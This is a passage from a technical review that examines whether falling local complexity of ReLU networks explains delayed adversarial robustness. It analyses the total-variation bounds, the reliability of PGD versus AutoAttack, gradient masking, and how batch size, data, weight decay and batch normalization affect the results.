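Theorem 7 holds for any number of input dimensions, though only for networks with one output. Rearranged as an upper limit on TV, it reads

TV ≤ [max C_l / (L·c_η)] · (LC + ξ + B·C_grad·C_bias)

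where LC is Patel and Montúfar's density. The proof starts from the chain rule. For any layer, the gradient of the output combines the gradients of the neurons in that layer with the sensitivity of everything after it. TV is therefore at most C_l times the average sum of the neurons' gradient norms in layer l. Adding this up over all L layers brings in every hidden neuron, and the sum of their gradient norms is also the main ingredient of LC.

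| Term | Meaning | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| C_l | Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer l | a larger value loosens it in proportion |
| L | number of layers in the sum | appears in the denominator, but LC also adds up over layers |
| c_η | density of the bias noise at distance η from its center | falls very quickly as η grows |
| ξ | correction for neurons whose pre-activation is more than η from switching | large when the data are far from the boundaries |
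| B·C_grad·C_bias | correction for neurons that cannot affect the output | practically zero in wide, fully connected networks |

Because of the first term, low LC keeps the bound on TV low only if the later layers do not amplify changes too much. If LC halves while the largest C_l triples, the bound rises by 50%, ignoring the corrections. The theorem does not rule this out during training.

Dirksen and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks at the start of training, when their weights are random. They use a version of the common He initialization, which scales the starting weights to the layer width so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. For very wide networks with d inputs, L hidden layers and no biases, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is proportional to √(d·ln(eL)), so going from 4 to 100 hidden layers raises it by only about half. The scale of the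 weights matters far more. Doubling all weights in a network with four hidden layers, which has five weight matrices, multiplies the constant by 2⁵ = 32. These estimates do not cover trained networks, and they are only a rough guide to the digit classifiers in this literature, whose layers are far narrower than the theory requires.

The correction ξ deserves more attention than it usually gets. The function 100(x − 0.5) can serve as a test, because for inputs between 0 and 1 it equals

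100·ReLU(x + 10) − 1050

The network's only boundary between linear regions is at x = −10, so its local complexity is almost zero, but its total variation is 100. The Lipschitz constant of the output layer is also 100, so dividing the total variation by it gives 1. The theorem still holds for this network, but only because ξ is at least as large as c_η.

ξ grows as the data move away from the boundaries, because in the proof it depends on the average squared pre-activations divided by η². A larger η reduces this ratio but also shrinks c_η. With σ = 0.05, c_η is about 4.8 for η = 0.05 and about 0.00003 for η = 0.25. The theorem is therefore weakest in the situation it is meant to explain, since it may permit almost any TV if region migration leaves most pre-activations large compared with σ.

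### What total variation leaves out

Multiplying the weights and bias of the last layer by 10 makes TV ten times larger but doesn't change the decision boundary or the linear regions. LC also stays the same because it counts only hidden neurons. This is consistent with Theorem 7, because every C_l also grows by a factor of ten, and with Proposition 6, because the margin grows along with TV. But judging by a plot of TV alone, the network would appear much less robust, even though its robustness hasn't changed.

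With more than two classes, adding the same steep function to every class score is another way to change TV without changing any prediction. The gradient of each score gets larger, but the differences between scores, which decide the class, stay the same. This is why Croce and colleagues use the slope of the difference between scores in d_D.

Gradients are more informative when the scale of the scores is known. Dirksen and colleagues review several proofs that networks have adversarial examples close to a given input, and the key step in each is showing that the gradient at that input is large. In a random network, the distribution of the weights also sets the typical size of the scores, so a large gradient means that a small change to the input can shift the scores by more than the margin. But after long training on the cross-entropy loss, the scores may have grown by an unknown factor.

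Patel and Montúfar also argue that low TV makes adversarial examples harder for PGD to find, because small gradients weaken attacks that rely on them. This is a weaker benefit than robustness, as the flat function g illustrates. Low TV at the data can reflect either a distant decision boundary or gradient masking.

### Local complexity and total variation in trained networks

Patel and Montúfar tested the connection on a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They estimated TV as the average gradient norm at test images. In their main run, they started with weights twice as large as in standard He initialization. LC and TV dropped late in training, and adversarial accuracy rose.

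Patel and Montúfar then repeated the experiment with standard He initialization and with initial weights three times as large. In both runs, adversarial accuracy again rose late in training as local complexity fell. The correlation between local complexity and total variation was clearest at high initialization scales and seemed to break down at lower ones. With standard initialization, total variation spiked late in training. They acknowledge that their theory does not seem to describe the dynamics fully in such cases.

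The spike in TV does not contradict Theorem 7, because the later layers may have become more sensitive at the same time. To check this, Patel and Montúfar estimated TV·L·c_η/max C_l, the lower bound on LC without the corrections. They used η = 1, which made the bound tightest. The estimate kept falling along with LC even while TV rose, and eight runs gave the same pattern. They conclude that growing Lipschitz constants can account for the rise in TV, so the rise need not mean the bound is loose.

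This conclusion is plausible, but the paper's estimate of the Lipschitz constants is crude. It is the norm of the product of the later layers' weight matrices, as if every neuron were on. This can be far too low. For example, ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) equals |h|, which has slope 1 or −1, but the product of its weights is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. Underestimating C_l makes the estimated lower bound too high, as does leaving out the corrections. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the later layers became more sensitive, but it does not establish how tight the theorem is.

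The run with standard initialization fits the theory least well. Robustness improved although TV did not fall, so a lower TV cannot explain the improvement. The class scores may have grown late in training, which would raise both the slopes and the margins. If the margins grew faster than the slopes, the decision boundary could have moved away from the data even as TV increased. Plotting d_D for each image over training, instead of TV, would help test this, although d_D is only a proxy for the true distance to the decision boundary when the edge of the region is closer than d_D.

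## The late rise in robustness and how far the attacks can be trusted

Patel and Montúfar developed their theory to explain training runs that Humayun and colleagues had published a year earlier. Those runs are the original evidence that a network can become robust just by training for longer. Adversarial accuracy rose late in training in several kinds of network, but most of the measurements used a fairly weak version of PGD. The reported robustness of one network is also so high that it casts doubt on the attack.

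### The training runs

Humayun and colleagues used much the same procedure throughout. They trained each network on ordinary examples with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. After each update, they attacked the test data with ℓ∞ PGD and recorded the adversarial accuracy. They used a weight decay of 0.01 for the MNIST networks and none for the others. They left out batch normalization, a layer that rescales each neuron's pre-activation using its mean and spread over a batch of examples.

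| Network | Data | PGD limits plotted (ε) | PGD steps | What rose late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers, 200 neurons wide | 1,000 MNIST images | 0.06 to 0.20 | 100 | adversarial accuracy |
| The same, with starting weights eight times as large | MNIST | 0.06 to 0.20 | 100 | test and adversarial accuracy |
| 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 10 | adversarial accuracy |
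| 5 convolutional and 2 linear layers | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.06 to 0.20 | 10 | adversarial accuracy |
| Narrow ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 10 | adversarial accuracy |
| Standard ResNet-18 | Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 0.06 to 0.20 | 10 | adversarial accuracy |
| GPT with 12 layers | Shakespeare, one character at a time | 0.03, on embeddings | 10 | adversarial accuracy |
| Small transformer | modular addition | none | none | test accuracy |

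The first MNIST run lasted 100,000 training steps. Adversarial accuracy started to climb after about 10,000, at about the time local complexity around the data began its final fall. The PGD attack used 100 steps of 0.0156, more than enough to move any pixel across its whole range.

The most striking result came from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where adversarial accuracy again started to rise after about 10,000 training steps. Humayun and colleagues describe robustness and ordinary accuracy as almost equal by 200,000 steps. The network had 16 filters in its first stage instead of the usual 64, and the PGD attack used only ten steps.

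The GPT run differs from the image runs in two ways. Local complexity began its second fall before test accuracy peaked and kept falling while adversarial accuracy rose, so part of the fall overlapped with ordinary learning. The attack also changed the token embeddings instead of the text. Embedding scale varies between models, so a limit of 0.03 could allow a large change in one model and a small one in another. Someone who can only type text cannot make such changes, because each character maps to one of a fixed set of vectors.

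The modular addition run is an example of ordinary grokking. Local complexity fell as the transformer began to answer unseen sums correctly, but Humayun and colleagues plot no adversarial accuracy for this run. It therefore supports a link between region migration and late generalization but provides no evidence of a link to late robustness.

### Fall, rise and second fall

Humayun and colleagues divide the course of local complexity, measured with their sign-change count, into three phases.

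1. **First fall.** The count drops soon after initialization. This phase depends on the architecture and the starting weights, and it is missing in the MNIST networks with enlarged starting weights.
2. **Rise.** Boundaries accumulate around training and test points, generally until the network fits its training data.
3. **Second fall.** The boundaries leave the surroundings of the data. This is region migration.

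In the fully connected MNIST networks, local complexity during the rise can be higher around training images than around test images, and during the second fall it drops more around training images. In the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the training and test curves are almost identical throughout training. The second fall in these networks can't be specific to memorized images, because it is just as large around test images.

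On MNIST, local complexity also falls around random points, which Humayun and colleagues draw uniformly from the range of the data and which look like static. If the boundaries had only moved from the digits into the empty space between them, we would expect the random points to gain boundaries. The boundaries may instead have gathered in a thin layer that random points rarely hit, or many of them may have left the range of the data.

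Humayun and colleagues argue for the thin layer using SplineCam pictures of a square that passes through three training images. In pictures from successive training steps, the lines gather around the decision boundary. The region counts fit this, since of four slices of equal area, the two near the decision boundary contained about three times as many regions on average as the two away from it. But all four counts come from one late checkpoint, step 95,381 of the run with enlarged starting weights, so only the series of pictures shows movement. Counting the regions in the whole square at every checkpoint would show how many region boundaries moved and how many disappeared from the square.

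The deeper layers contribute most to the new arrangement because their boundaries can bend to follow a curved decision boundary, while the first layer's boundaries are flat.

In the run with enlarged starting weights, robustness rose unevenly, going up and down periodically late in training. At each peak, more boundaries lay close to the decision boundary, which had become sharper. Humayun and colleagues saw the same periodic rearrangement of the boundaries in networks whose test accuracy had risen at the normal time.

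These swings are better evidence for a link than the overall trend. Any two quantities that change steadily late in training will appear related, but unrelated quantities are less likely to rise and fall together several times. The swings also make individual checkpoints unreliable. A researcher who reports the checkpoint with the highest adversarial accuracy will overstate the network's typical robustness, and one who stops at a trough may miss the effect.

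### How far "always" goes

According to the title of the 2024 paper, deep networks always grok. The claim in its first figure is narrower, that this course of local complexity "always results in delayed generalization or robustness". The formal statement of the main observation is narrower still and covers only "a number of training settings".

Six of the settings in the table combine standard starting weights with a measurement of adversarial accuracy. They cover fully connected, convolutional and transformer architectures, but five of the six are image classifiers. All six use Adam, and Humayun and colleagues leave other optimizers to future work. Delayed robustness appeared in all six, which suggests that it is common under these conditions but doesn't establish that it occurs in all deep networks. Humayun and colleagues also found that with batch normalization, delayed robustness on CIFAR-10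 either did not occur or came much later.

The phrase "or came much later" points to a weakness in the claim. If "always" means robustness arrives eventually, no finite run can refute the claim, because a network that is still fragile after 200,000 steps might become robust after two million. The claim is testable only with a deadline, such as a multiple of the number of steps the network needs to fit its training data.

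Patel and Montúfar independently replicated the late rise in adversarial accuracy in the MNIST experiment where they compared local complexity with total variation. The rise appeared at all three scales of their starting weights, so the effect on MNIST does not depend on one group's code or one choice of initialization. They also measured local complexity as a density, so its late fall is not just an artifact of the tiny neighborhoods in the sign-change count. But they used nearly the same network and the same number of MNIST images as Humayun and colleagues, so the replication does not extend the result to other data or architectures.

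Later accounts have dropped the qualifications. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, a Communications of the ACM news report on the work, says that grokking occurred in all of the group's tests with adversarial examples. In the same report, Humayun suggested only that grokking may be a symptom of how neural networks learn. Fahradyan and colleagues, summarizing the 2024 runs, write that adversarial accuracy "always exhibits a delayed transition".

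### How a saturated loss or a flat function can defeat PGD

A late rise in accuracy under PGD could mean that the decision boundary has moved away from the data or that PGD has stopped working. Both failures described earlier, the saturated loss and the flat function, become more likely late in training.

With two classes and a margin m between their scores, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Its gradient with respect to the input is

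∇L = −∇m / (1 + e^m)

As the margin m grows from 5 to 20, the factor 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks from about 0.007 to about 0.000000002. This alone does not weaken ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry and so takes steps of the same size however small the gradient is.

The problem starts with rounding in the gradient, which software usually computes from the class probabilities. The correct class contributes (p − 1) times the gradient of its score, where p is its probability, and every other class contributes its probability times the gradient of its score. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The correct class then drops out of the gradient, and PGD follows only the other classes' scores.

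This can push the attack in the wrong direction. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the correct score by 3 units and the rival score by 1. The attacker should darken the pixel, because the correct score then falls faster than the rival score. But if only the rival score enters the gradient, PGD brightens the pixel and the margin grows. Above a margin of about 104, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and an attack that starts at the original image never changes it.

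Long training without weight decay is likely to produce such margins, and Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay outside the MNIST runs. If a network's scores kept growing, its accuracy under PGD would rise late in training even if its decision boundary didn't move. A simple test is to divide all scores by a constant before computing the attack's loss. This changes none of the network's decisions, so a drop in adversarial accuracy would show that the original attack had missed some adversarial examples.

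Flatness is harder to rule out, because region migration produces something similar. In the SplineCam pictures from late training, the slopes are steepest near the decision boundary. Patel and Montúfar describe such networks as having "a nearly piecewise constant structure". The toy function g has the same structure in one dimension. It is flat around most inputs and drops steeply at its decision boundary.

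A trained network is rarely exactly flat, and PGD can follow even a tiny slope. But in a two-class network, the slope has the same direction throughout a linear region, so every step within the region goes the same way. If the decision boundary crosses the region within reach of the attack, this is the best possible direction under an ℓ∞ limit. If the steep part of the function lies beyond the region, the direction may be a poor guide to the nearest misclassified input, and ten steps may do no better than one large step.

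Random starts help here because some of them land beyond the flat part. The *Restarts and Ensembles* tutorial for SecML-Torch, an attack library, recommends several random starts because they often make the attack succeed on more inputs.

When a network's function is flat around an input, PGD can fail either because the decision boundary is far away and the network is truly robust there, or because the gradient doesn't lead to a nearby misclassified input. An attack that uses no gradients can distinguish these cases, at least if it is strong enough to find the mistakes that exist.

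### Reach, starting points and input scale

If PGD starts from the original image, ten steps of 0.0156 can change a pixel by at most 0.156, so clipping at 0.16 or 0.20 has no effect. The attacks at these two limits are then identical and give the same adversarial accuracy, which measures robustness to changes of at most 0.156.

A random start would change the attacks but would not fix the shortfall. At ε = 0.20, a pixel that starts at −0.20 and should move to 0.20 reaches only −0.044 after ten steps. When every pixel starts at a random position within the limit, pixels end up on average about 0.126 from their original values in the intended direction, compared with 0.156 without the random start. The random start may still help the attack escape a flat area.

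Humayun and colleagues specify the limits, the step size and the number of steps, but not the starting point or the scale of the inputs. Their code would show both, but the repository that AhmedImtiazPrio set up for *Deep Networks Grok All the Time and Here is Why*, an alternative title of the paper, contained only a note that the code was coming soon. The published curves may help, since a gap between the curves for limits of 0.16 and 0.20 would rule out a fixed start at the original image.

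The input scale matters even more. Many image classifiers standardize their inputs by subtracting each color channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.20 in the SecML-Torch tutorial for CIFAR-10. If an attack works on inputs standardized this way, a limit of 0.16 corresponds to only 0.032 on the original 0-to-1 scale. The following table converts the limits to the usual units of 1/255, one brightness level of an ordinary image.

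| Stated limit | If inputs run from 0 to 1 | If inputs run from −1 to 1 | If standardized with deviation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.06 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.13 | 33.2 | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| 0.16 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 8.2 |
| 0.20 | 51.0 | 25.5 | 10.2 |

The scale is fixed throughout a run, so it can't produce a late rise by itself. But it determines whether the final scores measure robustness to barely visible changes or to very obvious ones.

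### The AutoAttack check

Humayun and colleagues partly answer the objection about gradient masking by showing that accuracy under AutoAttack also rises during training. AutoAttack includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, so larger margins alone should not make it fail, and its Square Attack does not use gradients. Saturation or flatness alone therefore cannot easily explain a rise in accuracy under the full ensemble.

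The curve's caption does not specify the network, the data or the perturbation size. It places the rise "during delayed generalization", so the network may be the MNIST classifier with enlarged starting weights, the only one in the table whose test and adversarial accuracy both rose late. One curve cannot show "the universality of delayed robustness", although Humayun and colleagues conclude that it does. It also does not show how much of the rise on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette would remain under AutoAttack. Fahradyan and colleagues later tested several of their own networks with AutoAttack, using perturbation limits of 0.03 or less.

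PGD can also overstate how much a network's robustness has improved. If accuracy rose from 0% to 70% under PGD but only from 0% to 20% under AutoAttack, the late rise would be real but much smaller than it looked under PGD. Checking this requires plotting accuracy under both attacks for the same network at the same perturbation limit.

AutoAttack is not always the strongest attack either. In *AUTO-ART*, a preprint on robustness testing, Talluri (2026) describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that targets cases in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient. Talluri reports that it outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

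### How far PGD and AutoAttack can disagree

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the error can get. It examines TRADES, an adversarial training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced along with their analysis of boundary error. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by a factor β, to the ordinary loss. The penalty grows when an attack changes the network's output. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. Some runs went as expected, while others became what they call unstable.

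| Attack | Accuracy, regular run | Accuracy, unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoAttack: PGD with cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| AutoAttack: PGD with scale-free loss | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| AutoAttack: smallest change | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| AutoAttack: Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack: full ensemble | 20.3% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks better than the regular one both without an attack and under PGD, so someone who relied on PGD would choose it. Under AutoAttack, however, it is only about half as robust as the regular network. The PGD and AutoAttack results differ by 18 percentage points for the unstable network and by 4 for the regular one.

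The Square Attack results show that the cause was the gradients, which did not lead to the adversarial examples that existed. Square Attack uses random search, which has less information than an attack that knows the gradient, so it should normally do worse. It did in the regular run, where it left accuracy higher than any other part of AutoAttack, but in the unstable run it was the strongest of the four attacks by a wide margin. The other three use gradients, so an ensemble without Square Attack would have missed much of the problem.

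Chance had a large effect on the results. Li and colleagues repeated each setting with ten seeds and counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 3, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, seven of the ten runs were unstable. All ten were unstable with batches of 128, and none were with batches of 512. A single AutoAttack curve for delayed robustness might therefore not represent even other runs with the same settings.

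Masking can also start late. In one run it began in the 102nd pass through the data, after almost 20,000 updates, while accuracy under PGD fluctuated only slightly. In some other runs it disappeared without intervention. Periodic swings in adversarial accuracy, such as those on MNIST, could in principle come from masking that appears and disappears. Running Square Attack at several peaks and troughs would test this.

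But there are reasons to expect less gradient masking under ordinary training. TRADES trains the network against a gradient attack, and Li and colleagues argue that the network overfits to that attack by making gradients less useful. Ordinary training includes no attack, so it doesn't reward the network for doing this. The unstable network also had a jagged loss surface, whereas region migration makes the function smoother near the data. Their results show how much PGD can overestimate robustness, but don't establish that it did so in the case of delayed robustness.

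The difference between jagged and flat surfaces also affects how one can detect masking. Li and colleagues check whether an attack has converged using the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Under an ℓ∞ limit it works out to

FOSC = ε·‖∇L‖₁ − (z − x)·∇L

where x is the original input, z is the point at which the attack ended, ∇L is the gradient of the loss at z, and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The first term is the largest increase in loss that the gradient promises anywhere within the limit, and the second is the part of it that the attack has already used. A large value means that the attack stopped too early, as it often does on a jagged surface.

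On a flat function, however, ∇L is zero, so FOSC is zero too. PGD started at x = 1.5 on the toy function g doesn't move, yet its FOSC is the same as if it had converged perfectly. This test could therefore miss the kind of masking that region migration might cause.

Talluri uses FOSC to screen networks before running attacks that need more compute, and reports that 92% of the flagged configurations had masked gradients. This figure covers only flagged configurations, so it doesn't measure how many networks with masked gradients the screen missed. For networks late in training, an attack that doesn't use gradients is a safer check.

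### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

Talluri gives ε = 8/255 as the standard limit for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. If Humayun and colleagues used pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest limit they plot for ResNet-18 is almost twice as large. Near-equal ordinary and adversarial accuracy at that limit would be extraordinary for a network trained without adversarial examples.

As a rough comparison, the regular TRADES network trained against attacks the whole time and still lost more than 60% of its ordinary accuracy under AutoAttack. The percentages are not directly comparable because CIFAR-100 is harder than CIFAR-10, but the loss shows that a network trained for robustness can still be much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images.

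An unusually good result under a short PGD attack is therefore a reason to check the attack before comparing the result with adversarial training. The result would be much less surprising if the inputs were standardized, because a stated limit of 0.06 would then be only about 3/255 on the original pixel scale, less than half the standard limit. The limits of 0.16 and 0.20 would be close to the standard, and at these limits PGD could move at most 0.156 from the original image, which is almost exactly 8/255 on the pixel scale.

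A sanity check at ε = 0.5 needs neither the code nor a stronger attack. With pixels from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can get more than 10% right when there are ten equally common classes. If PGD with enough steps left ResNet-18 well above 10% at this ε, the gradients would be unreliable for the attack, and the scores at smaller ε would need checking with attacks that don't rely on gradients.

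## How training settings change the link, and where it fails

In the baseline runs, robustness rose late in training while local complexity fell. If the two are linked, a setting that makes one change happen earlier should do the same for the other. Humayun and colleagues varied one setting at a time and listed ten effects on delayed robustness. They plot adversarial accuracy for four of these effects and only local complexity for three. They cite no figure for the remaining three.

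| Setting | Range | Network and data | Local complexity (LC) | Delayed robustness | Curves shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 64 to 512 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | earlier migration | earlier | adversarial accuracy |
| Training images | 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | earlier migration | earlier | adversarial accuracy, LC |
| Randomly labeled images | 1,000 to 60,000 | fully connected, MNIST | longer rise, later migration | later | adversarial accuracy, LC |
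| Width | 20 to 2,000 neurons | fully connected, MNIST | earlier migration | earlier | LC only |
| Width | 16 to 64 filters | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | not shown | earlier | none |
| Depth | 2 to 6 layers | fully connected, MNIST | earlier migration | earlier | LC only |
| Depth | 6 to 12 layers | GPT, Shakespeare | not shown | earlier | none |
| Weight decay | 0 to 1 | fully connected, MNIST | conflicting accounts | later | LC only |
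| Batch normalization | without and with | convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | higher, with a smaller late fall | absent or much later | adversarial accuracy, LC |
| Batch normalization | without and with | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | not shown | absent or much later | none |

When an entry has curves only for local complexity, its stated effect on robustness appears to be inferred from when the regions migrate. Using those entries as evidence that migration and robustness go together would be circular.

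### Batch size, amount of data and random labels

With larger batches, adversarial accuracy rose earlier. Humayun and colleagues attribute this to less noise in the gradient, since an average over 512 images varies less from batch to batch than an average over 64. But larger batches also use more data per training step. Over 10,000 steps, the network makes about 102 passes through the CIFAR-10 images with a batch size of 512, compared with 13 with a batch size of 64. If the larger batch moved the rise from 10,000 steps to 5,000, adversarial accuracy would rise after half as many steps but four times as many passes. Plotting adversarial accuracy against the number of images processed would help separate the two explanations.

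A setting can also make robustness rise earlier just by speeding up all of training. For example, if a network fits its training data after 1,000 steps and becomes robust after 10,000, a setting that doubles the speed of training changes these numbers to 500 and 5,000, but robustness still takes ten times as many steps as fitting. To tell whether a setting affects late training in particular, one has to compare the onset of robustness with the step at which ordinary accuracy levels off.

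Increasing the number of correctly labeled MNIST images from 1,000 to 60,000 made both region migration and the rise in adversarial accuracy happen earlier, at every perturbation size plotted. The network with more data became robust after seeing each image far fewer times, because one pass over the data in batches of 200 takes 300 steps for 60,000 images and five for 1,000. The number of passes therefore can't explain the result here.

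With random labels, the same increase in training images had the opposite effect. The network can only memorize random labels because there is no general rule to learn. With more images to memorize, local complexity rose for longer and region migration came later. Humayun and colleagues also list robustness as delayed. Robustness in this experiment can only mean that a training image keeps its memorized label under attack, since no network can predict random labels for new images.

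These two experiments are the best evidence in the table that the timing of region migration and the timing of robustness are linked, since both came earlier in one experiment and later in the other. But the random-label result has a simple alternative explanation. Boundaries generally accumulate near the data until the network fits its labels, and random labels take longer to fit, so everything that happens after fitting comes later, whether or not migration causes robustness.

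This explanation works less well for the correctly labeled images, because fitting 60,000 images shouldn't take a network fewer steps than fitting 1,000. But extra data could also help robustness directly, because a typical test image then has closer training neighbors of its own class, which may keep the decision boundary farther away.

Fahradyan and colleagues hypothesize that the change comes relatively early in the pretraining of the Pythia language models because these models use a far larger dataset than any of the other networks in their study. The evidence for this effect of data comes from at most 60,000 images of digits, and nobody has varied the amount of text while holding the language model fixed.

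### Width and depth

Wider and deeper networks trained on MNIST reached region migration earlier, which Humayun and colleagues take to mean that grokking also happens earlier. Their width experiment used three-layer networks with 20, 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 neurons per layer. The narrowest networks started with so few nearby boundaries that the first fall in local complexity was too small to notice. As width increased from 20 to 1,000 neurons, the rise in local complexity began earlier and reached a higher peak around the training images.

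The peak was lower at 2,000 neurons than at 1,000, even though the network had twice as many neurons, so the share of neurons with a boundary near a training image fell by more than half. Humayun and colleagues interpret this as a possible sign of implicit regularization, the tendency of very large networks to learn simpler functions than they need to. If low local complexity at the peak made networks robust, the widest network should be the most robust at that stage of training, but the width experiment has no adversarial accuracy curves to test this.

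The radius of the neighborhood generally has little effect on the trend in local complexity, but the depth experiment contains an exception. In the shallowest network, local complexity fell a second time when measured with a large radius but not with a small one. Boundaries had left the wider surroundings of the training images, but some of the boundaries closest to the images had stayed. Whether region migration took place in this network therefore depends on the radius used to measure it. An attack reaches much farther than either radius, so it isn't obvious which measurement should predict robustness better.

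Depth also affected the height of the peak, but the effect varied between networks. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the peak rose with depth. Humayun and colleagues describe this as contrary to their MNIST results, yet the peak also rose with depth in one of their MNIST experiments. That experiment appears to be the one with enlarged starting weights, which could account for the difference. Local complexity followed a similar course when the smooth GELU function replaced ReLU in MNIST networks with three to five layers, but Humayun and colleagues again show no robustness curves for this comparison.

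### The conflict over weight decay

Humayun and colleagues report that increasing weight decay from 0 to 1 delays robustness in a fully connected network on MNIST. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they write that weight decay "both delays and hastens region migration", depending on the amount. In the appendix, they report that more weight decay delays or removes the second fall in local complexity, and that strong weight decay also shortens the rise and lowers its peak.

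All three accounts cite the same figure, whose caption describes an MNIST network, so at least one description of the network must be wrong. The figure shows only local complexity, so no robustness measurement supports the delay in robustness listed in the table. The highest weight decay in the range is also extreme, at 100 times the 0.01 used in the main MNIST runs. A network trained with such strong weight decay may never fit its training data properly, in which case it has no late phase in which to become robust.

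Patel and Montúfar find lower local complexity (LC) with more weight decay. This need not contradict a delay in the fall of LC, because the level of LC and the timing of its fall are separate. Suppose a network without weight decay peaks at an LC of 100 and ends at 20, while one with strong weight decay stays at 30 throughout. The second network has the lower LC in the middle of training and the higher LC at the end, and it never goes through region migration.

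The two ways of using local complexity (LC) to predict robustness give different answers for this second network. If a low level of LC predicts robustness, the network should be fairly robust from early in training. If the late fall in LC predicts robustness, the network should not develop delayed robustness. To decide between these predictions, researchers would need to measure adversarial accuracy over a range of weight decay values, along with the size of the weights and the accuracy on unaltered images. Until then, a lower LC caused by weight decay is not evidence of greater robustness.

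Patel and Montúfar's density depends on the scale of the weights even when the boundaries stay in place. Weight decay can therefore lower or raise this LC just by shrinking the weights, depending on how close the data are to the boundaries.

Later work has adopted only one of the accounts. Fahradyan and colleagues write that weight decay delays the characteristic changes in local complexity, so they set it to zero in nearly all their networks. They contrast this with the claim by Liu and colleagues that weight decay speeds up delayed generalization. If both effects are real, weight decay affects delayed generalization and delayed robustness in opposite ways, which would be hard to reconcile with a single explanation for both.

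### Why batch normalization places boundaries near the data

Batch normalization subtracts the batch mean μ from each neuron's pre-activation z, divides by the batch standard deviation s, and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

ẑ = γ·(z − μ)/s + β

(Implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Training starts with γ = 1 and β = 0, so a ReLU neuron initially switches where z = μ, and its boundary runs through the center of the batch. Changing the neuron's ordinary bias has no effect, because it shifts z and μ equally.

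To see why this places the boundary near the data, take a neuron whose weight vector w has length 1. Each example xᵢ has a projection pᵢ = w·xᵢ, and its distance from a boundary at projection c is |pᵢ − c|. Averaged over n examples with mean projection m, the squared distance is

(1/n)·Σ(pᵢ − c)² = s² + (m − c)²

The first term doesn't depend on c, and the second is zero only when c = m. So of all boundaries perpendicular to w, the one that centering produces has the smallest mean squared distance to the batch. Humayun and colleagues take this result from a 2022 paper by Balestriero and Baraniuk. The calculation for three examples with projections 2, 3 and 4 is as follows.

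| Boundary | Distances to the three examples | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| at 0 | 2, 3, 4 | 9.67 |
| at 3, the batch mean | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| at 4.63, after a learned shift | 2.63, 1.63, 0.63 | 3.33 |

The last row shows how training can undo the centering. In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive the boundary's position for any γ and β. For ReLU it lies at

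c = m − (β/γ)·s

so the mean squared distance becomes s²·(1 + (β/γ)²). In the example, s is 0.82. With γ = 1 and β = −2, the boundary moves two standard deviations, from 3 to 4.63, and the neuron is off for all three examples. Humayun and colleagues write that batch normalization puts the boundaries as close to the training data as possible, but this holds exactly only while β = 0.

A small mean squared distance also doesn't guarantee that a boundary is close to any particular example. If half the projections are −10 and half are 10, the boundary lies at 0, ten units from every example. When the two groups are different classes, region migration would put the boundary exactly there.

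Centering can do more harm when there are many classes. Suppose a neuron responds to one class in ten, with a projection of 10 for that class and 0 for the others. The mean is 1, so centering puts the boundary only one unit from 90% of the data. The standard deviation is 3, so training has to bring β/γ to −1.33 to move the boundary to 5, halfway between the groups.

For deeper layers, these distances are measured in the layer's input space, and how they relate to distances between images depends on how much the earlier layers stretch or shrink the space.

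### What happened with batch normalization

Humayun and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization after every convolution. With batch normalization, the first fall in local complexity disappeared. Local complexity rose for a long time and then fell somewhat, but stayed higher than in the network without batch normalization. Adversarial accuracy did not rise late in training, which makes this the clearest reported failure of delayed robustness.

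It's less clear what the failure means for the link with local complexity. The setting that kept more boundaries near the data also prevented robustness, as the proposed explanation predicts. But local complexity fell late in training, and the network still didn't become robust. Perhaps the boundaries have to move farther from the data before robustness improves, but this can be tested only if someone specifies beforehand how low local complexity has to be.

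Humayun and colleagues write in the text that batch normalization "removes grokking", but in their table they also allow that it may only delay grokking significantly. A run of finite length can't rule out such a delay. Fahradyan and colleagues relied on this finding and left batch normalization out of their ResNet-18, so their experiments aren't a replication of it.

Besides moving the boundaries, batch normalization makes each example's output depend on the rest of the batch and changes the size of the gradients. Either change could affect robustness. However, batch normalization doesn't change which functions the network can compute. As Qi and colleagues point out, the mean and standard deviation are fixed after training, so batch normalization then amounts to a change in each layer's weights and biases.

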